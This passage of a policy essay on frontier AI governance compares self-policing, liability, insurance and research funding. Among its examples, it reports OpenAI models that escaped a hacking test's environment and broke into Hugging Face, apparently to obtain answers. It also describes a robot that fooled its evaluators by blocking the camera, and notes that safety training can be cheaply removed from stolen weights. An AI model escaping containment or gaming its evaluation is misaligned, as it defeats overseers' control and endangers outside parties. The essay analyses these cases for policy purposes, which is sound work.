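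INPO may also depend on the kind of company it was built for. In 2026, start-ups planning new kinds of reactor were reluctant to join. An established utility with several old reactors has a lot to lose from another company's accident, while a start-up that hasn't yet opened its first reactor has less to lose and is in more of a hurry. Frontier AI developers look much more like the start-ups.

### What pilots report

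Self-policing in aviation relies more on information than on inspection. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when to descend. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

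Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to report mistakes to the space agency NASA through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes their names and looks for patterns. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, generally won't fine or suspend someone who reports an accidental violation within ten days, provided there was no crime or accident.

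Two features of this arrangement matter for AI. First, the people who made a mistake can report it themselves, so their company cannot easily keep it quiet. Second, they report to an agency with no power to punish them. In California, by contrast, AI developers report incidents to the state government, whose attorney general can sue them. Staff at AI companies have whistleblower protection, but whistleblowers usually accuse someone else, and an engineer who accidentally gave a model too much access needs a safe way to admit it.

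In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) studied nuclear power and aviation for lessons about AI and concluded that voluntary schemes had been key to improving safety in both. They address most of their recommendations to industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, which several leading AI developers set up in 2023. The lesson may be too optimistic if it comes only from industries with strong regulators. Aviation's voluntary system, for example, is backed by a compulsory one, under which an airline that ignores safety reports can lose its licence to fly.

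### Which of these conditions does AI have?

The successful schemes differ from Responsible Care in what happens to a member that performs badly, and in how much the other members care.

| | Responsible Care before 2002 | INPO | Aviation reporting | Frontier AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Each company grades itself | Visiting teams with staff from other operators | NASA studies reports from individuals | Developers and the evaluators they invite |
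| Cost of performing badly | Almost none | Higher premiums, pressure from peers, referral to the regulator | The FAA can punish anyone who fails to report | No industry penalty |
| One member's accident | Damages the industry's reputation | Could close everyone's plants | Makes people afraid to fly | Might hurt rivals or bring them customers |
| Regulator behind the scheme | Enforced pollution law, but not the codes | Can shut a plant | Can ground an airline | In the US, only improvised export controls |

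Frontier AI has few developers, which is one clear advantage for self-policing. Suppose a precaution costs a developer $10 million and cuts the chance of an accident by one percentage point, and that an accident at any developer would cost each of them $500 million in lost trust. The precaution is worth only $5 million to the developer that pays for it, so that developer won't take it, but it is worth $30 million to a group of six. Six companies can also watch one another closely, and each has a reason to push the others. With 160 members, as in Responsible Care, the joint benefit is far larger, but a careless company is much harder to spot.

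This depends on the accident hurting everyone. If customers moved to competitors instead, and the other five shared $500 million of extra business, the precaution would leave each of them $1 million worse off on average, so they would have no reason to demand it. This was much less of a problem in nuclear power because regulated utilities hardly competed for customers, and American liability law makes every operator help pay for a large accident at another's plant.

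Events in 2026 suggest that AI developers only partly share the risk from one another's failures. When the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models in June, its rivals kept operating, even though Anthropic said other models had the same weaknesses. A regulator that treats a fault as one company's problem gives the others little reason to look for it in their own products. But polls show that people worry about AI companies in general, and a major disaster would probably bring rules for all of them. The shared risk may become obvious only after an accident as serious as Three Mile Island, and the first such accident in AI might not be as survivable.

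The lack of sanctions and of a regulator is the larger problem. The White House accord has no penalties. If the Frontier Model Forum inspected a member and found it reckless, the forum could embarrass or expel it, but could not refer the case to an American regulator with ordinary powers to halt a release. An INPO for AI could usefully develop good inspectors before Congress creates such a regulator, but without that regulator it would probably end up more like Responsible Care.

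### Would an agreement to slow down be legal?

Even if developers wanted to discipline one another, competition law might stop them. King and Lenox note that antitrust rules often limit the penalties an industry's members can impose for breaking a collective agreement. Under American law, competitors may not make agreements that unreasonably restrict trade. If six developers agreed to release models more slowly, they would be restricting what they sell, and if they jointly refused to deal with a careless rival, that could look like a boycott.

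Good intentions are a weak defence under antitrust law. A professional society of engineers once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. The US Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978 because the law assumes that competition is in the public interest and does not let an industry decide otherwise. AI developers who agreed to a pause for safety reasons would be making a very similar argument.

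There is good reason for the suspicion. In 1969 the US government accused the major American carmakers of using a joint research programme on pollution controls to delay the technology, by agreeing that none would get ahead of the others. The companies settled without admitting it. AI developers could similarly abuse a safety agreement, for instance by setting a standard that only the existing leaders could afford to meet.

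The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree to do. Sharing test methods or warnings about a newly discovered fault is fairly safe, because it need not affect prices or output. Agreeing on release dates is far riskier. Developers can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan, but informal encouragement from officials does not make an unlawful agreement legal. Congress could exempt specified safety measures, or an agency with the legal power to do so could order a slowdown itself, since companies that obey the same government rule are not conspiring with one another.

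INPO avoids much of the difficulty by leaving the heaviest penalty to the regulator. Its members can inspect each other and compare scores, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decides whether a plant must close. The same division of labour would suit AI, but it doesn't exist yet. A developer can pause alone without breaking competition law, but Anthropic no longer promises to do that. It would prefer a joint pause, which is the kind most likely to need the government's permission.

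## Can liability and insurance make unsafe choices expensive?

People harmed by a model may still be able to sue its developer where no regulator can stop a release. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm to others, makes a developer count losses it could otherwise leave out of its accounts. It also applies to decisions no regulator has considered. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that companies can profit from AI agents nobody has properly checked because society bears much of the risk. It calls for liability rules that make companies pay for rare disasters too.

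### Negligence and strict liability

Under a negligence rule, a victim has to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability the developer pays for the harm it caused even if it took reasonable care.

Suppose a $10 million test would cut the chance of a $5 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%, reducing the expected harm by $25 million. Negligence and strict liability both encourage the developer to run the test. Under negligence, a court would probably find the developer careless if it skipped the test and the accident happened. But if it runs the test, it can ignore the remaining 0.5% chance, because it will owe nothing. Under strict liability, that chance still costs it $25 million on average, so a month's delay that removed the danger would be worthwhile even if it cost $20 million in sales.

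A perfectly informed court would also find the developer negligent for not waiting, but a real court would probably compare the developer with its competitors, none of which waited. When developers are racing, a negligence rule can therefore make the industry's unsafe practices the legal standard.

Strict liability could lead a developer to hold back a product worth having, because the developer would pay for accidents that no reasonable precaution could prevent, while most of the product's benefits might go to other people. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that frontier AI belongs in the same legal category as keeping wild animals and blasting with dynamite, activities dangerous enough for the law to accept this drawback. The Future of Life Institute's model bill takes the same approach.

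Fault is especially hard to prove when software acts on its own. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) imagine a user who asks an AI agent for a report on market trends. The agent launches other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user gave an innocent instruction, the developer sold a general-purpose tool, and nobody can sue the software. Mukherjee and Chang suggest that courts treat the system's observable features, such as its safeguards, as evidence of how careful the people behind it were.

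Contracts limit liability further. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) reports that OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Courts rejected such disclaimers for physical products in the last century, but the disclaimers still hold for software, according to Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*. These contract terms matter less for catastrophic risk, because a stranger who dies in an epidemic never agreed to them.

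### When the harm is larger than the company

A company is judgment-proof when it cannot pay for all the harm it might cause. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and cuts the chance of a $500 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The precaution is worth 0.5% × $500 billion, or $2.5 billion, to society. But a firm with $50 billion in assets can lose only $50 billion, so the precaution is worth 0.5% × $50 billion, or $0.25 billion, to the firm. The firm declines the precaution because it costs more than that.

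The incentive to make a disaster smaller is even weaker. Suppose another $1 billion precaution would leave the chance of disaster at 1% but cut the damage from $500 billion to $250 billion. Society's expected losses would again fall by $2.5 billion. The firm would gain nothing, because it would go bankrupt either way.

The first precaution pays for itself only if a firm has at least $200 billion to lose. Anthropic and OpenAI are worth more than that on paper, so liability might lead them to take it, although their value would probably collapse in the disaster itself. They still could not pay the damages for larger harms. If a model killed a million people and a court valued each life at $10 million, the damages would be $10 trillion, about ten times what either company is worth.

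This happened in Texas when a rule made oil and gas companies put up a financial guarantee against the damage their wells might do. Boomhower, whose study Trout cites in the article discussed below, found that about 6% of the companies left the business almost at once, mostly small firms with poor environmental records, and that environmental damage fell.

### How an insurer can act as a regulator

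Compulsory insurance can make a company pay now for the risk of a disaster that may be years away. An insurer that would have to pay for the disaster can charge more for risky behaviour, require safety measures, inspect the company, or refuse to cover it.

Refusing to insure an activity can be a powerful way to limit it. CSIS recounts that in 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil. Nearly all major oil ports require that insurance, so most of the world's tankers stopped taking Iranian cargoes, and Iran's exports fell sharply.

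But insurance can also make a company less careful because somebody else will pay for its accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. Which effect wins depends on whether the premium responds to what the company does:

| Insurance | What the $1 billion precaution saves the firm | Does the firm take it? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.25 billion | No |
| Full cover, with a premium that follows the risk | $2.5 billion | Yes |
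| Full cover, with a premium based on revenue | Nothing | No |
| $300 million of cover, with a premium that follows the risk | About $0.25 billion | No |

Full cover with a badly calculated premium is worse than no insurance, because it removes even the small reason the firm had to be careful. Insurers limit this danger by making customers pay the first part of any loss and rejecting claims from those who broke the policy's terms.

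Insurance also depends on liability, because a company that can never lose a lawsuit has nothing to insure against. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), the Institute for Law & AI's comments on California's draft report on frontier AI policy, corrects that report's suggestion that insurance alone would make companies bear their costs.

### Trout's case for a narrow mandate

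*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) sets out the conditions under which insurance reduces harm despite moral hazard. Cristian Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, though he says the company did not fund the research.

His framework starts with how far developers' incentives are from ideal without insurance, because an insurer can improve only decisions that are going wrong. Buyers hurt by a product can switch to a safer one, so insurers can help less in those cases. They can help most when accidents are rare, cost over $100 million and hurt people who didn't buy the product.

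Trout finds several such distortions in frontier AI besides judgment-proofness. Developers race for market share, and their founders tend to be optimistic. Developers also face a "winner's curse". If several of them estimate the danger of a new kind of model, the one with the lowest estimate is likely to release first, and that estimate is probably too low. An insurer that loses money when it underestimates risk could correct that optimism.

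Developers also have too little incentive to fund safety research, because one developer's discovery can protect everyone. A separate essay published by the Institute for Law & AI points out that liability does not solve this problem, though insurers sometimes can. American car insurers, for example, jointly fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose crash tests have influenced car design for decades. Trout notes that a few large insurers can cooperate more easily than hundreds of millions of drivers. Insurers have less of an advantage in frontier AI, which has only about half a dozen leading American developers, although rivalry and competition law make it hard for those developers to cooperate directly.

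The second part of the framework covers whether insurers will control moral hazard, which depends on the customer, the risk, the insurer and the structure of the market. Competing insurers may underprice a risk to win business, and each has little reason to pay for research its rivals can use.

Trout wants the government to require a few major developers to insure against the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. He would encourage them to form a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its customers. Pure captives, which are insurers that a company owns and uses only for itself, would not meet the requirement. A captive can help a company organise its savings, but no outsider has money at risk and therefore a reason to inspect the company. CSIS says OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly explored captives.

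A mutual insurer would give developers a financial stake in one another's safety, much as nuclear operators have, whose inspection scores affect their premiums. But the developers would own the insurer that inspected them, and they might all prefer easy terms. They might also hesitate to show their secrets to inspectors employed by their competitors. Trout's plan would work better if independent directors ran the mutual and a regulator could see its files.

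### The nuclear precedent

The closest existing model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress passed because private insurers would not take on the full risk of nuclear power. Under the Act, operators buy about $500 million of insurance for each nuclear site from a pool of private insurers. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country owes a retrospective premium of up to about $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion in total across roughly 95 reactors.

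The Act caps the industry's liability at the top of the two layers, roughly $16 billion including a surcharge for legal costs. If damages exceed the cap, Congress is to consider further compensation, but the Act guarantees no amount. In return for the cap, operators give up many of their legal defences after a serious accident, so victims don't have to prove negligence. Victims can also collect from the whole industry instead of one company that might be bankrupt.

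Critics object that the public bears the risk above the cap. The Japanese government has put the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at around $200 billion, more than ten times the American limit. The cap therefore works as a subsidy and weakens the incentive to prevent the worst accidents. Estimates of the subsidy range from about $600,000 per reactor per year, by the Congressional Budget Office, to more than $20 million. No accident has reached the second layer. Three Mile Island cost the insurers only about $71 million, so there is little evidence of how the Act would work in a catastrophe.

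*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes applying the nuclear liability model to AI. Developers would be strictly liable for catastrophes, up to a cap. Their liability would also be exclusive, meaning that victims could not sue anyone else in the supply chain. Trout presents this as a way to supplement regulation, not replace it.

CSIS describes a scheme, sketched by an AIUC-led group, that combines about $500 million of private insurance with an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars. If six developers shared a $20 billion pool equally, each would owe about $3.3 billion if an accident at any of them used up the pool, so they would have a strong reason to watch one another. But a careless developer would pay the same share as the careful ones, so it would consider only a sixth of the pool's losses when deciding how much risk to take.

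A cap at that level would also make the judgment-proof problem worse. If the industry could never owe more than $20.5 billion, the $1 billion precaution would be worth only about $0.1 billion to all six developers together, compared with $0.25 billion to the single uninsured firm. Liability would then give developers very little reason to take precautions, so safety would depend almost entirely on inspections and conditions.

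The government could keep each developer liable up to the value of its own assets and charge it a fee for the remaining risk. In the example, the pool and the firm's $50 billion would leave about $430 billion uncovered. A fee based on the expected loss would fall by $2.15 billion if the developer took the precaution, so the developer would take it. Even a rough fee would be better than a free guarantee, although officials would have to estimate a risk that nobody knows how to measure well.

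CSIS doubts that the nuclear model fits AI well. A reactor accident happens in one known place, whereas a faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once. This is a bigger problem for insuring the businesses than for insuring the developer, which is usually easy to identify. There are also far fewer frontier AI developers than nuclear reactors.

### The warning from cyber insurance

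The strongest evidence against relying on insurers comes from computer security. In 2002 California passed the first American law requiring companies to tell people when their personal data had been stolen. Victims began to sue, and companies bought insurance against the lawsuits. Ten years later, the Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand the market for this insurance. Officials hoped insurers would learn which protections worked and give discounts to companies that used them.

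*Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that cyber insurance mostly didn't make weak security cost companies more. Most insurers relied on questionnaires because technical inspections were expensive. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login, while leaving it off for some old accounts. Insurers based most premiums on revenue and industry, so better security earned little or no discount. This matches the third row of the table, except that the insurance gave only partial cover.

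Insurers also struggled to learn from past attacks. Companies hid many of them, and some insurers avoided collecting details that victims' lawyers could use against their customers. Attackers kept changing their methods, and a surge in ransomware, software that locks a company's files until it pays, surprised insurers in 2019 and 2020. Congress finally passed a law in 2022 requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents.

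Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same of AI insurance, because data about AI accidents are scarce and quickly go out of date, and models are even harder to inspect than computer networks. They conclude that governments should require reporting, audits and tests now instead of waiting for insurers.

Cyber insurance has a mostly poor record, but insurers' nervousness did help make multi-factor authentication standard, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. CSIS argues that cyber insurers failed because they lacked pooled data, common standards and a way to verify what customers told them. It says governments could help provide all three for AI.

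Trout's mutual would avoid some of these problems. An insurer with six customers and billions at risk could afford to inspect them closely, and it would have no competitor to undercut it. The cyber evidence is therefore a strong argument against expecting ordinary business insurance to make AI safe, but a weaker one against his plan. It does undermine any claim that insurers will learn how large the risk is from past losses. An insurer of AI catastrophes would have no such losses to study, so it would have to judge models by the same imperfect tests that regulators use.

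### The market in 2026

Ordinary insurers are mostly backing away from covering AI. CSIS reports that more than 60 American insurance groups have filed to exclude some AI losses from business policies, and state regulators have approved over 80% of such requests. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, drafted an exclusion for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover just because a lawyer mentioned AI. Some insurers have permission to exclude AI losses that they haven't used. But according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026), exclusions were still spreading in November, and most businesses hadn't checked whether any applied to them.

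The policies that remain often cover AI by accident. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) find in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that most of insurers' AI exposure is "silent", meaning that the policy neither mentions AI nor charges for it. Silent coverage is worse for safety than an exclusion, because careful and reckless companies pay the same premium, whereas an exclusion makes a company bear its own losses, if it can afford them.

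Insurers have good reason to be nervous about AI, because a fault in one model can cause losses for many customers at once. Suppose 10,000 businesses each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, an insurer can expect to pay about $100 million and will rarely pay more than $130 million. If all 10,000 use the same model and a fault in it would hit them all, the expected payout is still $100 million, but there is a 1% chance of paying $10 billion. Trout and colleagues say three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so the second case is a serious possibility.

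Specialist insurers sell AI cover, and some attach safety conditions. AIUC requires customers to meet its own standard for AI agents, with outside tests every quarter. Its cover is limited to $50 million per customer, which is useful for a business with an unreliable chatbot but nearly irrelevant to a catastrophe. The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, whom CSIS cites, think fears that AI risks can't be insured are exaggerated, and they expect the market to grow as cyber insurance did. They may well be right about ordinary losses.

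Frontier developers are far less well covered. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of insurance for new AI risks, less than a thousandth of the $500 billion disaster in the example. Insurance did not fully pay for Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Anthropic told investors that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). EconoTimes' summary of the same filing says the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident (*Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026).

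Trout and colleagues, who include researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, think that if insurers share data and standards, they could offer businesses billions of dollars of cover by 2030. For the worst risks, they suggest a mutual insurer owned by AI developers, government support, and catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. None of this is yet the compulsory cover that Trout's argument depends on.

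### Legal protection for verified firms

Liability law has not filled the gap. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. A revised EU directive on defective products now covers software, but CSIS notes that the original version led to few successful claims. British law mostly doesn't treat AI as a product, so victims usually have to prove negligence against a standard of care that is still unsettled. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) points out that California's SB 53 also leaves liability aside.

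Some American states are instead offering companies protection from lawsuits if an independent verification organization (IVO) approves their systems. Connecticut's pilot begins in July 2027 and will license up to five IVOs. Participation is voluntary, and courts will give a successful verification a defined weight as evidence. CSIS favours licensing IVOs, but discloses that Fathom, the non-profit that developed the idea, sponsored its research.

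A bill in Ohio, still in committee in August 2026, goes much further. A company verified by an independent verification organization (IVO) would be presumed not liable for the kinds of harm the IVO's check covered. A victim could overcome that presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that the company committed intentional misconduct, misled the IVO, or hid a serious risk it discovered later. Gross negligence would not be enough, which makes the bill more generous to companies than Dean Ball's certification scheme.

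Such protection can reward safety if the IVO is strict, but it also reduces how much an insurer stands to lose. If verification cut victims' chance of winning in court from 50% to 5%, the expected payout would fall by 90%, and the insurer would lose most of its reason to inspect. The IVO would then have to do the work of the court and the insurer as well as its own.

### Near misses and harms beyond repair

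Courts and insurers compensate harm with money, which cannot compensate a million dead people, and after an existential catastrophe there might be no court to sue in. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own filing warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

Noema proposes punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation in order to punish and deter. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed applying them to smaller accidents that reveal a risk of much worse ones. The developer would then pay for that risk while the company still existed and had money.

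The extra amount a developer should pay for a near miss depends on how often near misses become catastrophes, which no court knows. If a $10 trillion catastrophe occurs once for every 1,000 near misses, an extra $10 billion for each near miss makes the developer account for the full risk. If it occurs once for every 100, the extra payment has to be $100 billion. A firm with $50 billion could pay the right amount only if there were at least 200 near misses for each catastrophe.

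In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a hacking test escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find the answers. According to CSIS, the intrusion touched no customer data. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full log and $100 million worth of computing for community defences, and OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS published its report in September. Ordinary compensation might cover the clean-up, but it would not account for the harm the models could have done in the same escape if they had had a more dangerous goal.

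American law would make a large punitive award difficult. Courts usually require malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation are constitutional. If Hugging Face's losses were $10 million, the limit would be around $90 million, far below $10 billion. California and New York also forbid insurers to pay punitive damages. The ban prevents moral hazard but gives insurers no reason to look for the danger. The compulsory insurance in Trout's 2024 proposal would cover events that "easily could have caused" a catastrophe, so insurers would lose money on near misses too.

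Heavy damages for near misses would encourage developers to hide them. Aviation gets pilots to report mistakes by protecting them from punishment, and a law could similarly reduce the damages for developers that report promptly. Hugging Face discovered the break-in itself and announced it five days before OpenAI acknowledged that its models were responsible. If the models had escaped their test environment but stayed inside OpenAI's own network, no outside victim could have discovered the problem or sued.

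## Can funding turn research toward safety?

Fines and lawsuits make dangerous choices more expensive. Funders can instead try to make safer technology so good or so cheap that developers choose it even without penalties. Economists have worked out this idea most fully for climate change, where governments want researchers to improve clean energy instead of finding better ways to burn fossil fuels.

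### How a temporary subsidy can redirect research

Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, model an economy that can use clean inputs or dirty ones, such as solar power and coal. In each period, every scientist decides which kind of technology to work on. Scientists who succeed get a patent for one period, so they choose the kind they expect to earn more from. The expected profit from clean research, divided by that from dirty research, is

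(ηc/ηd) × (pc/pd)^(1/(1 − α)) × (Lc/Ld) × (Ac/Ad)

where c and d stand for clean and dirty, η is a scientist's chance of success, p the price of the input, L the number of workers producing it, A how advanced the technology already is, and α the share of income spent on machines.

In the model, two effects draw scientists to whichever technology is ahead: inventions build on earlier ones, and a bigger industry buys more machines. A price effect draws them toward the lagging technology, because its input is scarcer and more expensive. If buyers can easily swap one input for the other, the first two effects outweigh the price effect. Dirty technology starts ahead, so all the research then goes into it until the environment collapses.

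Suppose clean technology is half as advanced as dirty technology, and whichever one scientists work on improves by about 2% a year. Suppose also that α is a third and the elasticity of substitution is 3, meaning that a 1% rise in one input's relative price cuts its relative use by 3%. Clean research then earns only about 40% as much as dirty research. By the paper's formulas, a government could move every scientist to clean research with a subsidy that starts at about 160% of its profits. After 40 years, clean technology would be ahead and scientists would keep working on it without the subsidy. If the government waited ten years to begin, the subsidy would have to start at about 235% and last 50 years.

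This works only if the two inputs are close enough substitutes:

| Elasticity of substitution, if α is a third | Where research goes without a policy | What prevents disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 or more | To the technology that is ahead | A temporary subsidy, if the environment starts in good enough condition |
| Between 1 and 1.5 | To the technology that is ahead | Permanent intervention |
| Below 1 | To the one that lags, then to both | An end to long-run growth |

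Acemoglu and colleagues would also tax pollution, because a research subsidy does little about today's emissions. A tax alone would be an inefficient way to steer research, and in one of their examples it would have to start 40 times higher than a tax combined with a subsidy. There is good evidence that financial incentives can steer research. *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics*, a review chapter, finds that innovation responds to fuel and energy prices.

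### Is safety research like clean energy?

Most safety research looks like a complement to capability research, the case in the last row of the table. Developers need both, because a method for catching deceptive models doesn't replace a more capable model the way a solar farm can replace a coal plant. Research flows to a lagging complement only if buyers pay more for it when it is scarce. Customers have little reason to pay for protecting strangers from a catastrophe, so that kind of safety might always need a subsidy.

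The comparison works better for a different way of building capable systems. If engineers could verify how a new design would behave, and it performed as well as today's models, developers could switch to it as power companies switch to solar, and the subsidy could end. But 40 years is a long time in AI, and in Gan's race model the most dangerous stretch of progress lasts only 18 months.

Safety and capability research also share methods and people. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that better fossil fuel technology does not improve renewable technology, though they say some spillover would not change their main results. Spillover is large in AI. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, teaches models to refuse harmful requests and to write better summaries.

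Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, recommend that safety researchers try to avoid improving general capabilities. *Safetywashing* (2024) suggests that anyone who proposes a new safety test should report how closely its scores track general capability. If the two rise together, a funder may be paying for progress that developers would have made anyway.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, estimates how much this uncertainty matters. In his model, a regulator fixes how a developer divides its computing power before knowing how well safety research works. If safety work doesn't advance capability, the best fixed rule leaves the risk of catastrophe at most 0.28 percentage points above what a fully informed regulator could achieve with the same kind of rule. If safety work might advance capability, the gap can reach 5.9 points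 in the main case.

Surprisingly, the gap arises because spillovers reduce how much moving computing power into safety delays better models. An informed regulator would therefore choose more safety. In these tests, learning whether safety work spills over was more valuable than learning how productive it is.

### Speeding up the protective technologies

Differential technology development is the policy of advancing protective technologies before dangerous ones. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues recommend it to governments, companies and philanthropists in *Differential technology development*. The protective technology might defend against the dangerous one or replace it. The paper gives low-emission technology as a precedent.

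The main objection is that nobody can reliably tell in advance which technologies will be protective. A new technology's effects are hard to predict, and by the time they are obvious, the technology is hard to stop. In AI safety, for example, opinion has reversed about putting alignment papers in training data. Sandbrink and colleagues reply that it is sometimes possible to predict a technology's effects and sometimes possible to change its timing, which is a modest claim and probably correct.

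How accurately a funder must sort projects depends on how much harm a mistake does. Suppose a protective project does 1 unit of good and a mistaken one does h units of harm. Funding helps on balance if more than h/(1 + h) of the funded projects are protective. If a mistaken project does three times as much harm as a protective one does good, more than 75% must be protective. If it does a fifth as much, 17% is enough.

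I think h is usually low for alignment grants, because thousands of people are already trying to make models more capable and an accidental contribution adds little. It could be much higher for an idea that nobody else was close to finding. Sorting is easier outside AI. For example, cleaner indoor air would help in an epidemic whether or not an AI model helped cause it, and air filters wouldn't help someone make a pathogen.

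### Four ways that funding alignment can backfire

In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) advise governments and foundations that fund alignment to look for work that mainly reduces large risks. They define alignment as how far an AI system acts as its developer intended. Alignment makes a system more useful as well as safer, and developers already have good reasons to pay for usefulness. Examples of work that mainly reduces risk include detecting unusual behaviour and deliberately creating small misaligned models to study how they go wrong, though some of the paper's reviewers disagreed with its examples.

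Guest and colleagues call the first danger the **relative progress problem**. Alignment work can speed up capabilities more than safeguards. A more useful model earns money for training the next one and helps with the research. Insights can also leak across. One team said that interpretability research, which studies a model's inner workings, had inspired its design for handling longer texts. Some applicants will describe capability research as safety research to get a grant, and warnings about powerful AI can make people want to build it. (Worries about AI risk helped motivate the founders of Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI.)

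Guest and colleagues suggest that funders require applicants to explain why their project reduces risk in particular, then ask outside experts to challenge the explanation. Funders could also share some findings only with people working on safeguards, although this makes the findings harder to check. Developers could make others less eager to race by promising to share AI's benefits, and safety advocates could help by talking less about military uses.

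Another danger is a **false sense of security**. In one experiment, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so the people judging it thought it had succeeded. A method that works on today's models may fail on stronger ones. Guest and colleagues argue that the world may have benefited because Microsoft didn't do more to align its Bing chatbot, whose strange behaviour alerted people to the problem without doing much harm. Companies may also do safety work mainly for show.

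The remedies are outside audits that look for hidden faults, independent reviews of developers' safety claims, and plain statements about whether a method is expected to work on stronger models. Developers should also keep the ability to restrict or withdraw a model after release.

The **dangerous valley** is a range of risk in which a system is safe enough for its developer to release but not safe enough to benefit society. Suppose a model would benefit society by $10 billion, of which the developer would keep $5 billion. An accident would cost society $100 billion, of which the developer would bear $20 billion. The developer gains from releasing the model if the chance of an accident is below 25%, but society gains only if it is below 10%.

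If alignment research cuts the risk from 40% to 20%, the developer releases a model it would have held back, and society loses $10 billion on average. If the research cut the risk to 5% instead, society would gain $5 billion on average. The valley matters less if the developer would have released the model anyway. Cutting the risk from 24% to 12% then saves $12 billion on average, even though the model is in the valley before and after. Developers in a race release at higher risks, so alignment research is less likely to change whether they release.

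Guest and colleagues propose letting a regulator block releases that society would not accept. A "windfall clause", under which developers share very large profits, would bring developers' interests closer to society's. Guest and colleagues also propose restricting access to large computing clusters and protecting model weights from theft, so that fewer people could make a reckless release.

The last danger is the **bad principal problem**. The principal is whoever the system is aligned with, usually its developer. If the principal wants to do harm, alignment makes the system a better tool for doing it. A totalitarian government, for example, could use a well-aligned system for mass surveillance with less fear of losing control of it. The problem does not include ordinary users who ask a chatbot for help with a weapon, because a system aligned with a responsible developer should refuse.

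Someone who steals a model's weights can retrain it to follow their instructions. Guest and colleagues noted in 2023 that anyone with a model's weights could remove most of its safety training for a few hundred dollars. They recommend licences for developers of powerful models, controls on computing power, better security, and limits on publishing weights. Society could also punish misuse and use AI to fix weaknesses before attackers find them.

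They expect that funders can manage all four problems well enough for alignment work to be very beneficial. But a grant-maker can carry out only some of these remedies. It can choose projects carefully and pay for independent reviews, but not license a developer or block a release. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that much safety research succeeds only if somebody can slow or stop development. For example, evidence that a model is dangerous does little good if its developer releases it anyway.

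### Who pays when a project fails?

The prizes and purchase commitments that Watney favours differ from grants and tax credits mainly in who loses money when research doesn't work. Suppose a team needs $10 million to develop a safety tool and has a 20% chance of success:

| Type of funding | Funder's cost if the project fails | Team's loss if it fails | What the team must earn from success to break even |
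|---|---|---|---|
| Grant for the full cost | $10 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| Prize | Nothing | $10 million | A $50 million prize |
| Purchase commitment | Nothing | $10 million | $50 million profit from promised sales |
| 30% tax credit | $3 million | $7 million | $35 million profit from ordinary sales |

Grants suit early research by people who couldn't afford to lose $10 million, but the funder has to pick the right team in advance. With a prize, the funder only has to define success. That would be fairly easy for a contest to find faults that the organisers had planted in a model, but very hard for a prize for showing that a model has no hidden faults. A badly written rule would reward teams for exploiting it.

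A purchase commitment also needs a clear specification, but it ensures that somebody wants to use the result. Governments and the Gates Foundation made a $1.5 billion commitment of this kind for pneumococcal vaccines. In AI, funders might promise to buy a monitoring tool for government systems once it met a standard.

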